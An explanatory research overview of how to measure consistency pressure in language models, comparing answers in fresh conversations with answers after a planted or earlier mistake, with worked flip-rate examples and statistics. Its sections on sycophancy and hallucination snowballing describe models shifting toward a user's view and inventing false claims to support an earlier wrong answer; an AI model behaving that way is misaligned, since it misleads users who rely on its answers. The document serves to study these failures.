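# Measuring consistency pressure in language models by comparing fresh answers with answers given after an earlier mistake

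## What does it mean to ask a model the same question with and without its earlier answer?

A chat model, a language model trained to reply to messages, sometimes gives a wrong answer early in a conversation and repeats it when the same question comes up later, even though it would answer correctly in a new conversation. To measure this effect, researchers ask the question with nothing before it, ask it again after a message that already contains the wrong answer, and compare the two sets of answers. Consistency pressure is the part of the difference that the earlier answer causes.

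A model that repeats an error may lack the knowledge to answer correctly, in which case it would go wrong in any conversation, or it may have the knowledge but fail to use it because of what is already in this one. Only its answers in a new conversation can distinguish the two. Tsui (2025) points out in *Self-Correction Bench* that missing knowledge requires a more capable model, while unused knowledge requires different training or a change in how people run the model. For someone in the middle of a conversation, starting a new one helps only if the model has the knowledge and isn't using it.

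### How a chat model receives a conversation

A language model receives a chat as one long text, although to the person typing it looks like an exchange between two parties who both remember it. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and software, describes how a program joins the messages into a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. For most models, the program adds special tokens that show where each message begins and whether it belongs to the user or the assistant. A system message with general instructions can come first. The sequence usually ends with a marker that opens a new assistant turn, which the model then continues. Without that marker, some models continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The markers differ even between models that share the same base, and the wrong ones make a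 model perform much worse, so an experimenter needs the right ones for any comparison to mean much.

The model itself keeps nothing from its previous reply, so each new reply starts from the whole text again. OpenAI describes each text generation request as independent and stateless. Anthropic's interface is also stateless by default, and the caller sends the full history with every request, according to the company's *Using the Messages API*. Both companies also offer to store a conversation on their servers so the caller doesn't have to resend it, but the stored text still has to go back into the model. When a developer chains replies this way, OpenAI charges for all the earlier tokens as input each time.

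An assistant turn is therefore just labeled text, and the model need not have written it. Anthropic tells developers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves. This gives experimenters three options.

- They can delete an answer. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, a 2026 paper, compares conversations in full with the same conversations after removal of the assistant's turns.
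- They can replace it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, put "xx" where the model's first answer had stood, and in one experiment a wrong answer.
- They can invent one that the model never gave.

An experimenter can ask a language model the same question again with no memory of its first answer, which is impossible with a human subject. Kumaran and colleagues built their experiment on this difference. An experimenter can also return to the same point in a conversation as often as needed. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, save a conversation when the model first accepts a false claim, then start several separate continuations from that point so that no test question influences another.

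One recent restriction concerns the reasoning that many current models write before the visible reply, which the developer may keep hidden. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the newest Claude models tie each block of reasoning to everything before it. If a caller edits an earlier message and sends a later block back, the interface either rejects the request or drops the block. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* of November 2026 extend this check to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. A researcher can still write a false answer into the visible history of these models, but cannot edit the start of a real conversation and keep the reasoning that followed.

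### One question, two inputs

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The right answer is Canberra, and a common wrong one is Sydney. In the fresh condition, the model receives this question as a single user message. In the history condition, it receives three messages: the question from the user, "Sydney" in an assistant turn, and the question from the user again. The model and its settings are the same in both conditions. "Sydney" is a planted answer here because the experimenter wrote it.

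A model assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question, and the history can shift those probabilities. Let x be the question, a any possible answer and c the history. Then P(a | x) is the probability of answer a in the fresh condition, and P(a | x, c) is its probability in the history condition. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) write these two distributions with π in *Pigeonholing*. Researchers usually define an answer by its content rather than its exact words, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one answer and their probabilities are added together.

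Consistency pressure concerns one answer only, the one that already stands in c. If w is that answer, the quantity of interest is

P(w | x, c) − P(w | x)

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" 4% of the time in the fresh condition and 30% of the time after the planted "Sydney", a difference of 26 percentage points. Accuracy may fall by a different amount. For example, if the model also answered "Melbourne" more often, accuracy would drop further, but that extra drop would be a sign of general confusion rather than a pull toward the earlier answer.

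The difference between the two conditions measures consistency pressure only if the planted answer caused it. But the history condition is also longer, includes the question twice, and has the form of a conversation already under way. Dutta and colleagues call a fresh context a "composite reset" because in their experiments it removes the user's pressure, the model's own commitment, the recency of the answer and the constraints of the discussion at once. A stricter design compares the history with a matched control, which is a second history identical to the first except for the element under study.

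*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) compares two runs that differ only in the assistant's earlier answer, which is "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. A check confirms that the inputs differ in exactly one token, so any difference in what follows must come from that token. Because both runs include an earlier answer, the comparison shows how much the next answer differs after "Yes" and after "No", but not how far either moves it from what the model would have answered with no history. The second question is also a different one about the same subject ("Is chess a sport?", then "Is chess a game?"), so the design measures how committing to one answer affects the answer to a related question, not whether the model repeats an answer.

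Researchers have not settled on terminology. Armstrong uses "self-commitment", Kumaran and colleagues borrow "choice-supportive bias" from psychology, and Nam and colleagues use "pigeonholing", which also covers wrong answers that the user suggests.

### Sampling and temperature

At each step a model computes a score for every token it could write next. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and in ordinary use the software then draws one token at random according to them. This is sampling. If z is a token's score and T a setting called the temperature, the token's probability is

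exp(z / T) ÷ (the sum of exp(z / T) over all tokens)

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. Suppose there are only two candidates and their scores differ by 1. The higher-scoring token then has a probability of about 73% at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, its probability approaches 100%. Always taking the most probable token is called greedy decoding.

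When its answers are sampled, a model can give two different answers to the same question even without any conversation history. To account for this, Nam and colleagues draw 50 answers per question in many of their tests. Armstrong reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly instead of sampling, which is possible because the models are open-weight (anyone can download and run them). Dutta and colleagues run their local models at temperature zero with a fixed seed, the number that starts the random draws.

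Greedy decoding removes most of the noise, but it makes a gradual effect look all-or-nothing. If the earlier answer raises the probability of "Sydney" from 10% to 45% and "Canberra" keeps the other 55%, the greedy answer stays the same and the experiment records no effect. A much smaller rise, from 49% to 51%, would change the answer to "Sydney". Experimenters also can't always set the temperature, since Anthropic warns that doing so can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5.

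Repeated sampling also provides a precise definition of errors that the conversation did not cause. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent when the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further independent samples all agree with it in meaning. A model will very probably repeat such an error after any history, including one that contains its own wrong answer, so the repetition is not evidence of consistency pressure.

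### Choices that every experiment has to make

The most natural choice for the earlier mistake is one the model has just made itself. But such mistakes occur only on questions the model gets wrong, which are often questions it cannot answer, so it is hard to tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or fails to use it. Tsui prefers planted errors for this reason, since an experimenter can plant one on a question the model is known to be able to answer. However, a planted error may be something the model would hardly ever write. For multiple-choice questions, Nam and colleagues plant a random wrong option. For questions with open answers, they sample the model repeatedly and plant its most common mistake. This is more realistic, but the model already has some probability of making that mistake in the fresh condition, so subtracting the fresh rate matters more. The error can also come from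 a different model's draft. One of Tsui's three datasets consists of language-model solutions that contain genuine errors.

The earlier answer can appear with or without reasons. If it is just "Sydney", the model can only be influenced by the fact that the answer is there. If it includes a paragraph defending Sydney, a model that repeats it may have followed the arguments. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) separates these influences by planting a verdict alone, a rationale of the length the model normally writes, a rationale twice as long, or filler of the same length that claims careful thought but contains no argument.

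Nam and colleagues repeat the question and the wrong answer up to ten times before asking the final question. More repetitions make the test stronger, but they also lengthen the conversation and reinforce a pattern that the model may simply continue.

The simplest way to ask a question again is to repeat it word for word. Kumaran and colleagues instead tell the model that its original answer is visible above and that it may change it. In tests on edited histories, Dutta and colleagues ask for an answer from the model's own knowledge, "disregarding any prior claims". Both wordings invite the model to reconsider, so results obtained with them may not hold when the question is simply repeated. Even simple repetition may hint that the model should reconsider, since people often ask again when the first answer did not satisfy them.

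Tsui's main test places an error at the end of the model's current message and has the model continue that message, without asking a second question. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) describes a similar situation within one reply, where a model writes "Yes" or "No" first and then an explanation to fit. This is close to consistency pressure, but Tsui's test checks whether a model corrects itself mid-reply, not whether it gives the same answer when asked again. The test is also harder to run on recent commercial models because it requires a prefill, which is text that the caller places last for the model to continue. Anthropic accepts prefills only on Claude 4.5 and earlier models. This restriction doesn't affect answers planted in an earlier turn, since they aren't prefills.

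### Tests in which the user disputes the answer

A larger body of research, mostly on sycophancy, covers what happens when the user objects. Sycophancy is the tendency of models to shift toward the user's view. In one sample conversation from *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), the user asks which planet is known as the Red Planet. The assistant correctly answers Mars, and the user replies that most people disagree and asks whether the model is sure.

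In a test like this, the user's objection pushes the model away from its earlier answer, while consistency pressure pulls it back. The outcome shows only which was stronger. A model that keeps its answer may be drawing on correct knowledge or merely repeating what is already in the conversation. A test of consistency pressure should therefore have the user say nothing for or against the earlier answer. Nam and colleagues assume a user who gives no corrective feedback, and Armstrong's conversations contain no request for the model to agree with itself.

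The fresh condition is also less useful in these tests. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) notes that a bare challenge has no single-turn version, because it needs an earlier answer to challenge. Some of this research is still relevant. Huang and Zhang pair every disputed conversation with a control that deletes only the user's objection. The control has a question, an answer in an assistant turn and a request to answer again, so it is itself a history condition.

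## Can a model recognise in a new session the errors it defended in an old one?

In the spring of 2023, Muru Zhang and four colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes/no questions that both models often got wrong. The models backed up their wrong answers with false claims. When the researchers asked the same model about one of those claims in a new session, it usually said the claim was false. Their paper, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, proposes that one early mistake leads a model into further mistakes it would not otherwise make. It calls this effect "hallucination snowballing", where a hallucination is a falsehood that a model states as fact.

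The experiment is an early comparison of a model's answers with and without its own mistake visible to it. But in the new session the model answered a different question from the one it had first got wrong, which limits what the result can show about consistency pressure.

### The 2023 experiment

The researchers looked for questions that a model would answer before explaining, and that take more computation than it can do before its first word. These models are transformers, neural networks that do a limited amount of computation per token. Theoretical results cited in the paper suggest this is too little to test whether a large number is prime, or whether a route connects two points in a network. A model that opens with "Yes" or "No" will therefore sometimes give a wrong answer and then have to explain it.

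They wrote three sets of 500 questions:

- **Primes.** Is this number prime? All the numbers are primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the correct answer is always "Yes".
- **Senators.** Was there ever a US senator who represented a given state and attended a given college? The researchers removed every pair for which such a senator existed, so the correct answer is always "No".
- **Flights.** The question lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asks whether a series of flights leads from one city to another. It never does, so the correct answer is again "No".

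All the questions in each set have the same correct answer, so a model that gets one wrong has to make a specific false claim, such as a factorization or the name of a senator, which the researchers can check.

With greedy decoding, 95.67% of GPT-4's replies and 98.40% of ChatGPT's began with "Yes" or "No". Averaged over the three sets of questions, ChatGPT answered 60% wrongly, while GPT-4, by reputation the better model, answered 83% wrongly.

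One question was whether 9677 is prime. GPT-4 wrongly answered "No" and added that 13 × 745 = 9677, though the product is 9685. In a new session, the researchers asked whether 13 is a factor of 9677, and GPT-4 correctly said no. They concluded that GPT-4 had the relevant knowledge, and that its opening "No" had led it to give a false factorization consistent with that answer.

They ran the same kind of check on every wrong answer. For the primes, they asked about each claimed factor separately. For the senators, they asked whether the person had represented the state and whether the person had attended the college. For the flights, they gave the list again and asked whether the claimed flight was valid. They counted a claim as snowballed only if the model rejected it in the new session. GPT-4 once wrongly said that Willis Smith, a North Carolina senator, had gone to Dartmouth, but they did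 not count this claim because GPT-4 repeated it in the new session.

ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. These are unweighted averages of three very different results. ChatGPT, for example, rejected 97% of its invented flights but only 37% of its invented factorizations. The 2024 conference version of *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* adds Llama-2-70B-chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and a March 2024 rerun of the two OpenAI models. The first figure in each table cell is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, and the second is the share of those cases in which it rejected its own false claim.

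| Model | Flights | Primes | Senators |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), 2023 | 82% / 97% | 68% / 37% | 31% / 64% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 88% / 94% | 75% / 93% | 87% / 74% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 97% / 97% | 50% / 87% | 53% / 97% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2024 | 97% / 96% | 95% / 99% | unclear |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 76% / 93% | 99% / 97% | 53% / 90% |

The paper reports two of its senator results inconsistently. It gives 68.6% for ChatGPT in 2023, but its counts (98 of 153) work out to 64%. For GPT-3.5 in March 2024, it reports 371 wrong answers in one place and 471 in another.

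### Step-by-step prompting and temperature

When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to each question, the models reasoned before answering, so the first token no longer determined the answer. Wrong answers fell from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. Both models got every senator question right.

In a new session, GPT-4 rejected the false claims behind 55 of its 58 remaining errors. ChatGPT did so for 123 of 139 flight errors and neither of its 2 prime errors, or 87% overall. The paper reports an average of only 44% for ChatGPT because it gives the two tasks equal weight. In one flight reply, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E when there were only two, then listed a third that did not exist. The paper treats the wrong count as the early mistake and the invented flight as its consequence.

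The prompt did not help in every case. Llama-2-70B-chat still got 67% of the questions wrong. When the researchers combined three problems into one question, ChatGPT got 60% wrong and GPT-4 57% despite the prompt, often because the models again answered before working anything out. (The sample question for the combined prime set asks whether any of three numbers is not prime, and one of them is 2171, which equals 13 × 167. Some of the answer key may therefore be wrong.)

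At temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9, the average error rates and rejection rates of both OpenAI models stayed within a little over two percentage points of the greedy results, so greedy decoding did not cause the effect.

### What a rejected factor shows

The check is much easier than the original question. Checking whether 13 divides 9677 takes one division, while showing by trial division that 9677 is prime takes 25, one for each prime up to 97. GPT-4's correct answer about 13 shows that it could judge that one factor, but not that it could tell whether 9677 is prime. By the paper's own argument it could not, at least not in its first token. If the researchers had asked the primality question again in a new session with greedy decoding, GPT-4 would almost certainly have given the same wrong answer. They did not look for questions that a model answers correctly in the fresh condition and wrongly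 in the history condition. The change they found between sessions was in the model's verdict on a supporting claim.

Producing a factor is also a different task from judging one. A model might invent bad factors whenever it has to supply some and reject them whenever it only has to check, even if its earlier answer has no influence. Asking for factors without the opening "No" could test this, but the experiment didn't include such a run. Step-by-step prompting removes the opening answer, but it also lets the model do more computation before it answers, so the drop in errors could come from either change.

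Having only one correct answer per set causes another problem with the primes. Every claimed factorization is false, so "No" is always the right reply to the check. A model that answered "No" to everything would get every prime wrong and then reject every factorization, which would look like perfect snowballing. GPT-4 came close to this in March 2024, when it got 494 of 500 primes wrong and rejected the factorization in 478 of those cases. A stronger tendency to answer "No" would also explain why, in under a year, GPT-3.5's error rate on primes rose from 68% to 95% and the share of its own factorizations it rejected rose from 37% to 99%.

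That explanation does not work for the flight and senator questions, where the wrong answer is "Yes" and the model has to switch to "No". The senator set seems the most convincing of the three, because the check often included a true claim alongside the false one. For example, GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania. In the new session it confirmed the state, rejected the university and said he had gone to Bowdoin College. Its first reply had also mentioned Bowdoin, but had added that he later attended Pennsylvania's law school, which would make the "Yes" correct.

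On harder material, a model may miss its own errors even in a new session. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open mathematical problems, reports that a model tended to accept its own flawed proof when it checked the proof in the same session, and still often missed subtle flaws when it checked in a separate call. The paper gives no counts for this, but a research-level proof is harder to check than a single division.

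### Later uses of the same questions

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models from 2023 and 2024 on 1,500 questions from the three sets. GPT-4 got 86% wrong, and the other models got between 39% and 89% wrong. The sample prompt tells the model to say yes or no first, which forces it to commit early. The researchers did not check the supporting claims in a new session, so their figures show only that the wrong first answers persisted. They also searched a large collection of web text, which they used as a stand-in for the Llama models' training data. It commonly contained the correct college for the senators those models got wrong. The training data therefore probably included the right information, though this doesn't prove that the models had learned it.

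*SCE* (2025) also reuses the prime and senator questions, but with prewritten wrong answers. There seems to be no published rerun of the full two-session test on models from 2025 or 2026. Many of these models reason before they reply, so they no longer have to commit to "Yes" or "No" first, and the 2023 rates may not hold for them. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) studies a related effect, in which one unsupported claim makes the next more likely to be unsupported, and finds it stronger in larger models.

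### Replacing the first wrong fact

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, ran a control that the 2023 experiment lacked. They kept the beginning of a model's reply and changed only the fact it had committed to. They asked GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B, at temperature zero, 200 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, many of them obscure. Of the 600 replies, 128 stated a wrong fact and built at least one further claim on it. The researchers dropped 17 in which the model hedged or refused, leaving 111: 72 from ALLaM, 21 from Qwen and 18 from GPT-OSS.

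One question was "Who developed Japan's first arc lamp?" The answer is Ichisuke Fujioka. GPT-OSS-120B named a different engineer and added an employer and a city for the demonstration. The researchers cut the reply off at the wrong name and had the model continue from the correct one. In another run it continued from "Shoichi Tanaka", which is also wrong. They also asked for the answer in a new session. Two annotators, who did not know which condition they were scoring, counted the false or unsupported claims after the name.

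With the correct fact in place, the share of replies with at least one later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. The continuations were about as long as before, so the model did not make fewer errors simply by writing less. But a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much. On the 97 items where the model refused neither continuation, 45% of replies contained a later error after the correct fact and 39% after the wrong one, a difference that chance can easily explain (p = 0.38). In a new session, the models gave the right answer on only 2 of the 111 items.

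Sadi and colleagues conclude that the first errors came from missing knowledge rather than from the models suppressing answers they knew. That is probably right for these questions, but the way they chose the questions almost guaranteed it. They included each question because the model had just got it wrong with no earlier conversation, which is already the fresh condition. At temperature zero, the same wording would have produced the same answer, so they had to rephrase the question for the new session. They acknowledge that obscure questions are the least favorable setting for finding suppressed knowledge, and they propose a follow-up with questions that each model answers correctly in isolation.

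Part of the drop from 92.5% may also come from how the researchers selected replies. They picked ones in which the model had elaborated on its mistake, and a continuation from a new starting point may not elaborate as much. The paper does not settle whether the later claims depended on the first fact, so that replacing it with any other would break the chain, or whether some of them were separate inventions that the model happens to make less often after a new start.

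The low score in the new session is consistent with the 2023 result because Sadi and colleagues ask about the first wrong fact, while Zhang and colleagues ask about the claims that follow it. GPT-4 would probably have failed the first check too, since it could not immediately determine whether 9677 was prime.

The 2026 figures come from a corrected analysis. The first version identified each item by its question alone, so when two models got the same question wrong, one model's data overwrote the other's, and only 90 items remained. The corrected version uses all 111, and the researchers have released both scripts.

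### The same error in the model's reply or the user's message

Tsui keeps the error and the task the same and changes where the error stands. In one of the simplest items, the question is "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and the error is "The answer is 3." The error appears either in the model's own unfinished reply or in the user's message, right after the question. In the paper's example, the model ends its reply without a correction in the first case, and in the second it answers that the sum is 2. A model that corrects the error in the user's message evidently has the knowledge to do so. Tsui calls the failure to use it in the model's own reply the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

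1 − P(correct | error in the model's reply) ÷ P(correct | error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0 means that the model reaches the right answer equally often whether the error is in the user's message or in its own reply, and a blind spot of 1 means that it never does so when the error is in its own reply. If it never reaches the right answer in either case, Tsui sets the value to 0. On 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted reasoning errors, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% of the time when it was in the model's own reply, a blind spot of 97%. Because the measure is a ratio, a much smaller gap can give a similar value. On a harder set, the same model scored 18.1% and 2.0%, a blind spot of 89%.

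The average for 14 open-weight models without a reasoning phase is 64.5% across these two mathematics sets and a third set of 286 trivial questions. For Claude Sonnet 4 the average is 41.4%.

This comparison avoids the main weakness of the 2023 experiment, since the model faces the same problem both times. But the two conditions differ in the error's position in the conversation as well as its apparent author. After "The answer is 3." the model's reply is already complete and it can stop, whereas a user's message calls for a new reply. Tsui notes that the design cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models clearly had the knowledge to correct it, and part of the gap may come from their stopping too early.

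The 64.5% applies to planted errors. When Tsui gave small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) their own mistakes in the user's message, they corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. That is far below the 67% and 87% reported in 2023, but both the models and the task were different. Zhang and colleagues extracted one false claim and asked a yes/no question about it, while Tsui's models had to find the mistake and then reach the right answer. How often a model recognizes its own error in a new context probably depends a great deal on how precisely the question identifies the error.

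A blind spot of 64.5% does not mean that models repeat 64.5% of their wrong answers, because they never receive the question a second time. The test also has no error-free run to show how often the model would have been right in the fresh condition. If the question were repeated, the model would have to answer again and couldn't leave the mistake uncorrected just by ending its reply. It might then correct itself more often, or it might copy its previous answer.

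## How is a flip rate computed?

Researchers use the word "flip" in two senses. The first is a difference in correctness between conditions, where the model answers a question correctly in the fresh condition and wrongly in the history condition, or the reverse. After a planted wrong answer, consistency pressure makes harmful flips (from right to wrong) more frequent. The second is a change of answer within one conversation, which consistency pressure makes less frequent.

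A high flip rate is evidence against consistency pressure in Huang and Zhang's paper but evidence of it in Nam and colleagues' paper, because the two define a flip differently. Huang and Zhang count a flip when the model abandons the answer in its earlier turn, so a model that always copied that answer would score 0%. Nam and colleagues test controversial claims and count a flip when the model drops its usual stance for the opposite one they planted, so a model that always copied the planted stance would score 100%. Their flip rate rises from under 5% without the planted stance to 28% when it appears in an assistant turn.

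The two usages coincide when the history contains the model's own first answer, because that answer is also its fresh answer. A change from a right answer to a wrong one is then both a harmful flip and a change of answer, and consistency pressure makes such changes rarer.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in the fresh condition and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. The experimenter then plants a wrong answer to each question and asks again. Of the 70 right answers, 36 turn wrong, and of the 30 wrong ones, 6 turn right, which leaves 40 right answers. The experimenter also asks all 100 questions a second time with no history. Sampling alone turns 10 of the 70 wrong and 10 of the 30 right, and these rates are the redraw baseline.

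Write RW for the number of questions that go from right to wrong, WR for wrong to right, RR and WW for those that stay as they were, and N for the total. Then:

- accuracy drop = (RW − WR) ÷ N
- harmful flip rate = RW ÷ (RR + RW)
- beneficial flip rate = WR ÷ (WR + WW)

These formulas use only correctness. Measures of repetition also need to know which wrong answer the model gave. With w again the planted answer, x the question and c the history:

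- repeat rate = P(w | x, c), the share of all second answers that equal w
- share of errors identical to the planted one = answers equal to w ÷ all wrong answers
- excess repetition = P(w | x, c) − P(w | x), the difference introduced earlier as the measure of consistency pressure

In the example, 50 of the 60 errors after the planted answer match it. In the fresh condition, 10 of the 30 errors happen to match it too.

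| Measure | After the planted answer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40 of 100 (40%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Harmful flips | 36 of 70 (51%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Beneficial flips | 6 of 30 (20%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| Repeat rate | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Errors identical to the planted one | 50 of 60 (83%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| Answers that differ from the planted one | 50 of 100 (50%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |

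Accuracy falls by 30 points, but excess repetition is 40 points. The 10-point difference comes from questions on which the planted answer replaced a different wrong answer. Wrong answers other than w fell from 20 to 10, and replacing one wrong answer with another does not change accuracy.

The harmful flip rate of 51% overstates the effect of the planted answer, because 14% of the right answers would have turned wrong in a plain redraw. A redraw would also have corrected 33% of the wrong answers, so the beneficial flip rate of 20% does not show that the history helped. Compared with the redraw, the planted answer caused 26 additional harmful flips and prevented 4 beneficial ones, which together make up the 30-point drop.

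The redraw baseline follows from how reliably the model answers each question. If p is its probability of being right on a question, the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is p(1 − p), and so is the chance of the reverse order. A redraw therefore produces, on average, equally many flips in each direction:

- baseline harmful flip rate = mean of p(1 − p) ÷ mean of p
- baseline beneficial flip rate = mean of p(1 − p) ÷ mean of (1 − p)

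In this example, the right-to-wrong flip rate is 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or about 14%, and the beneficial (wrong-to-right) flip rate is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or about 33%. The beneficial rate is higher only because fewer questions start out wrong than right. Accuracy stays at 70% because 10 answers change in each direction, so unchanged accuracy doesn't mean that the answers stayed the same.

### Denominators and starting accuracy

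Papers use different denominators. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, divide harmful changes by the number of answers that were right at first and beneficial changes by the number that were wrong, as in the formulas above. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) divides both by the total number of answers. In the worked example, that would change the harmful rate from 51% to 36% and the beneficial rate from 20% to 6%. When both rates are over all answers, the beneficial rate minus the harmful rate is the change in accuracy. The harmful rate over initially right answers is the risk that a right answer becomes wrong.

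The conditional rates connect to accuracy through an identity that both *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) and Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, derive. If a is the starting accuracy, then

accuracy change = (1 − a) × beneficial flip rate − a × harmful flip rate

Zhang gave 29 open-weight models their own first answers with an instruction to revise. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made 19.1% of its right ones wrong. On yes/no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers but made only 5.4% of its right ones wrong. Yet the 8B model gained 25.5 points of accuracy, because it started at 17% and had few right answers to lose, while the 70B model started at 89% and lost 1.1 points.

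*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* points out that at a starting accuracy of 90%, the beneficial rate must be more than nine times the harmful rate for accuracy to rise. Simply resampling the answers gives exactly this break-even ratio, a ÷ (1 − a), where a is the starting accuracy, because the flips in the two directions cancel. In an accurate model, a beneficial rate several times the harmful rate may therefore reflect only sampling.

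Qu and colleagues note that questions a model first gets wrong are likely to be harder than those it gets right. This difference in difficulty can cause a gap between the two flip rates, so each rate needs its own baseline.

### Measuring repetition

The share of errors identical to the planted one depends on how the experimenter picked the planted error, since a common mistake matches by chance more often than a random one. Nam and colleagues plant random wrong options, so on a four-option test, a model unaffected by the history would match the planted option in a third of its errors, whichever wrong options it tends to choose. Their result of 45% for Gemma 2 2B after two planted repetitions is thus only about 12 points above chance. The share also doesn't reflect how often the model errs, so a model that makes two errors in 100 answers and copies the planted error both times scores 100%.

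Subtracting P(w | x) deals with both problems. But when w is an error the model has just made, the estimate of P(w | x) has to come from other samples, because the sample that supplied w always contains it. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) estimates P(w | x) from 24 independent answers to the same problem by counting how many are wrong in the same way as the previous attempt.

Excess repetition can also be expressed as a ratio. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) compares the log probability of a wrong action before and after it appears in the record. The actions are mostly tool calls, which are commands that a model writes for other software to run. The paper tests six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and an error message follows each failed call planted in the record. Despite the error message, the failed call becomes about 2.8 times as probable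 per token. Its share among four candidate actions rises from 6% to 54%, and the models reproduce it exactly in 19% of cases under greedy decoding, up from none.

All three numbers describe the same experiment. The ratio can be large even when the change is too small for any user to notice. For example, a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% is tenfold but adds only 0.09 percentage points. The greedy figure does not show gradual increases.

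The repeat rate can be high even when excess repetition is negative. In *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), a follow-up on Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello, Gumaan separates failed moves by how likely the model was to play them beforehand. Under greedy decoding, the model never played the unlikely moves before they were in the record, but played 22% of them afterward. It repeated 38% of the likely moves, even though these had become less probable. Only the unlikely moves became more probable, although the repeat rate alone would suggest a stronger pull toward the likely ones. An experiment that plants improbable errors may therefore find more excess repetition than one that uses the same model's own mistakes.

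### Uncertainty in paired comparisons

Both conditions use the same questions, so the analysis should take the difference on each question first and average afterwards. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows why this is more precise. The variance of a difference between two averages is

variance of the first + variance of the second − 2 × their covariance

Scores in the two conditions usually rise and fall together, because hard questions are hard in both. Their covariance is then positive, so an analysis that ignores the pairing overstates the uncertainty.

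With one answer per question in each condition, the standard error of the accuracy drop is

√[(h + b − (h − b)²) ÷ N]

where h and b are harmful and beneficial flips as shares of all N questions. In the worked example, h is 0.36 and b is 0.06, so the standard error is 5.7 points and the 95% interval runs from about 19 to 41 points. Without pairing, the standard error would be 6.7. The gain is modest because the planted answer changed so many results. It is larger when few results change: Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, calculate that ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large when two runs with 50% accuracy disagree on a tenth of the questions.

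Kübler and colleagues recommend McNemar's test when each question has one answer per condition. The test excludes questions with the same result in both conditions. Each remaining question is a flip, and if the history had no effect on accuracy, it would be equally likely to be harmful or beneficial. The example has 42 flips, 36 harmful and 6 beneficial. If the history had no effect, the probability of at least 36 harmful flips out of 42 would be about 1 in 700,000. The redraw has 10 flips in each direction, so it gives no evidence of a change in accuracy.

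The test compares the number of flips in each direction and doesn't measure how common flips are overall. Kübler and colleagues argue that a flip rate by itself has no natural null hypothesis, since hardware rounding errors flip some scores even between identical runs. An experimenter can apply the same test to repetition of the earlier wrong answer, w, by counting the questions on which the model gives w only in the history condition and those on which it gives w only in the fresh condition. This measures consistency pressure more directly than a test of correctness does, because it excludes errors other than w.

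A single answer per question leaves much to chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from sampling different answers to one question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Sampling several answers per question reduces only the prediction noise. In Miller's example, where the model's probability of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two samples per question cut the variance of the average score by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. No number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds, so reducing it further requires more questions.

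When each question is sampled several times, it has a rate in each condition rather than a single flip-or-no-flip result, and the analysis averages the differences between those rates. Huang and Zhang do this with their matched controls. For each item, they take the share of replays that abandon the earlier answer, subtract the corresponding share in the control, and average over items.

Many researchers compute a confidence interval with the bootstrap, which draws new datasets at random from the observed one, with replacement, and recalculates the result for each. The bootstrap has to draw whole questions, each with all of its answers from both conditions. Suppose an experiment has 100 questions and 50 answers to each. Drawing individual answers treats the data as 5,000 independent observations. If the answers to each question all agreed, there would be only 100, and the standard error would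 be about seven times too small. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, draws whole groups for this reason. The same applies to other groups of related items, such as questions about one passage. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller finds that the correct standard error is three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

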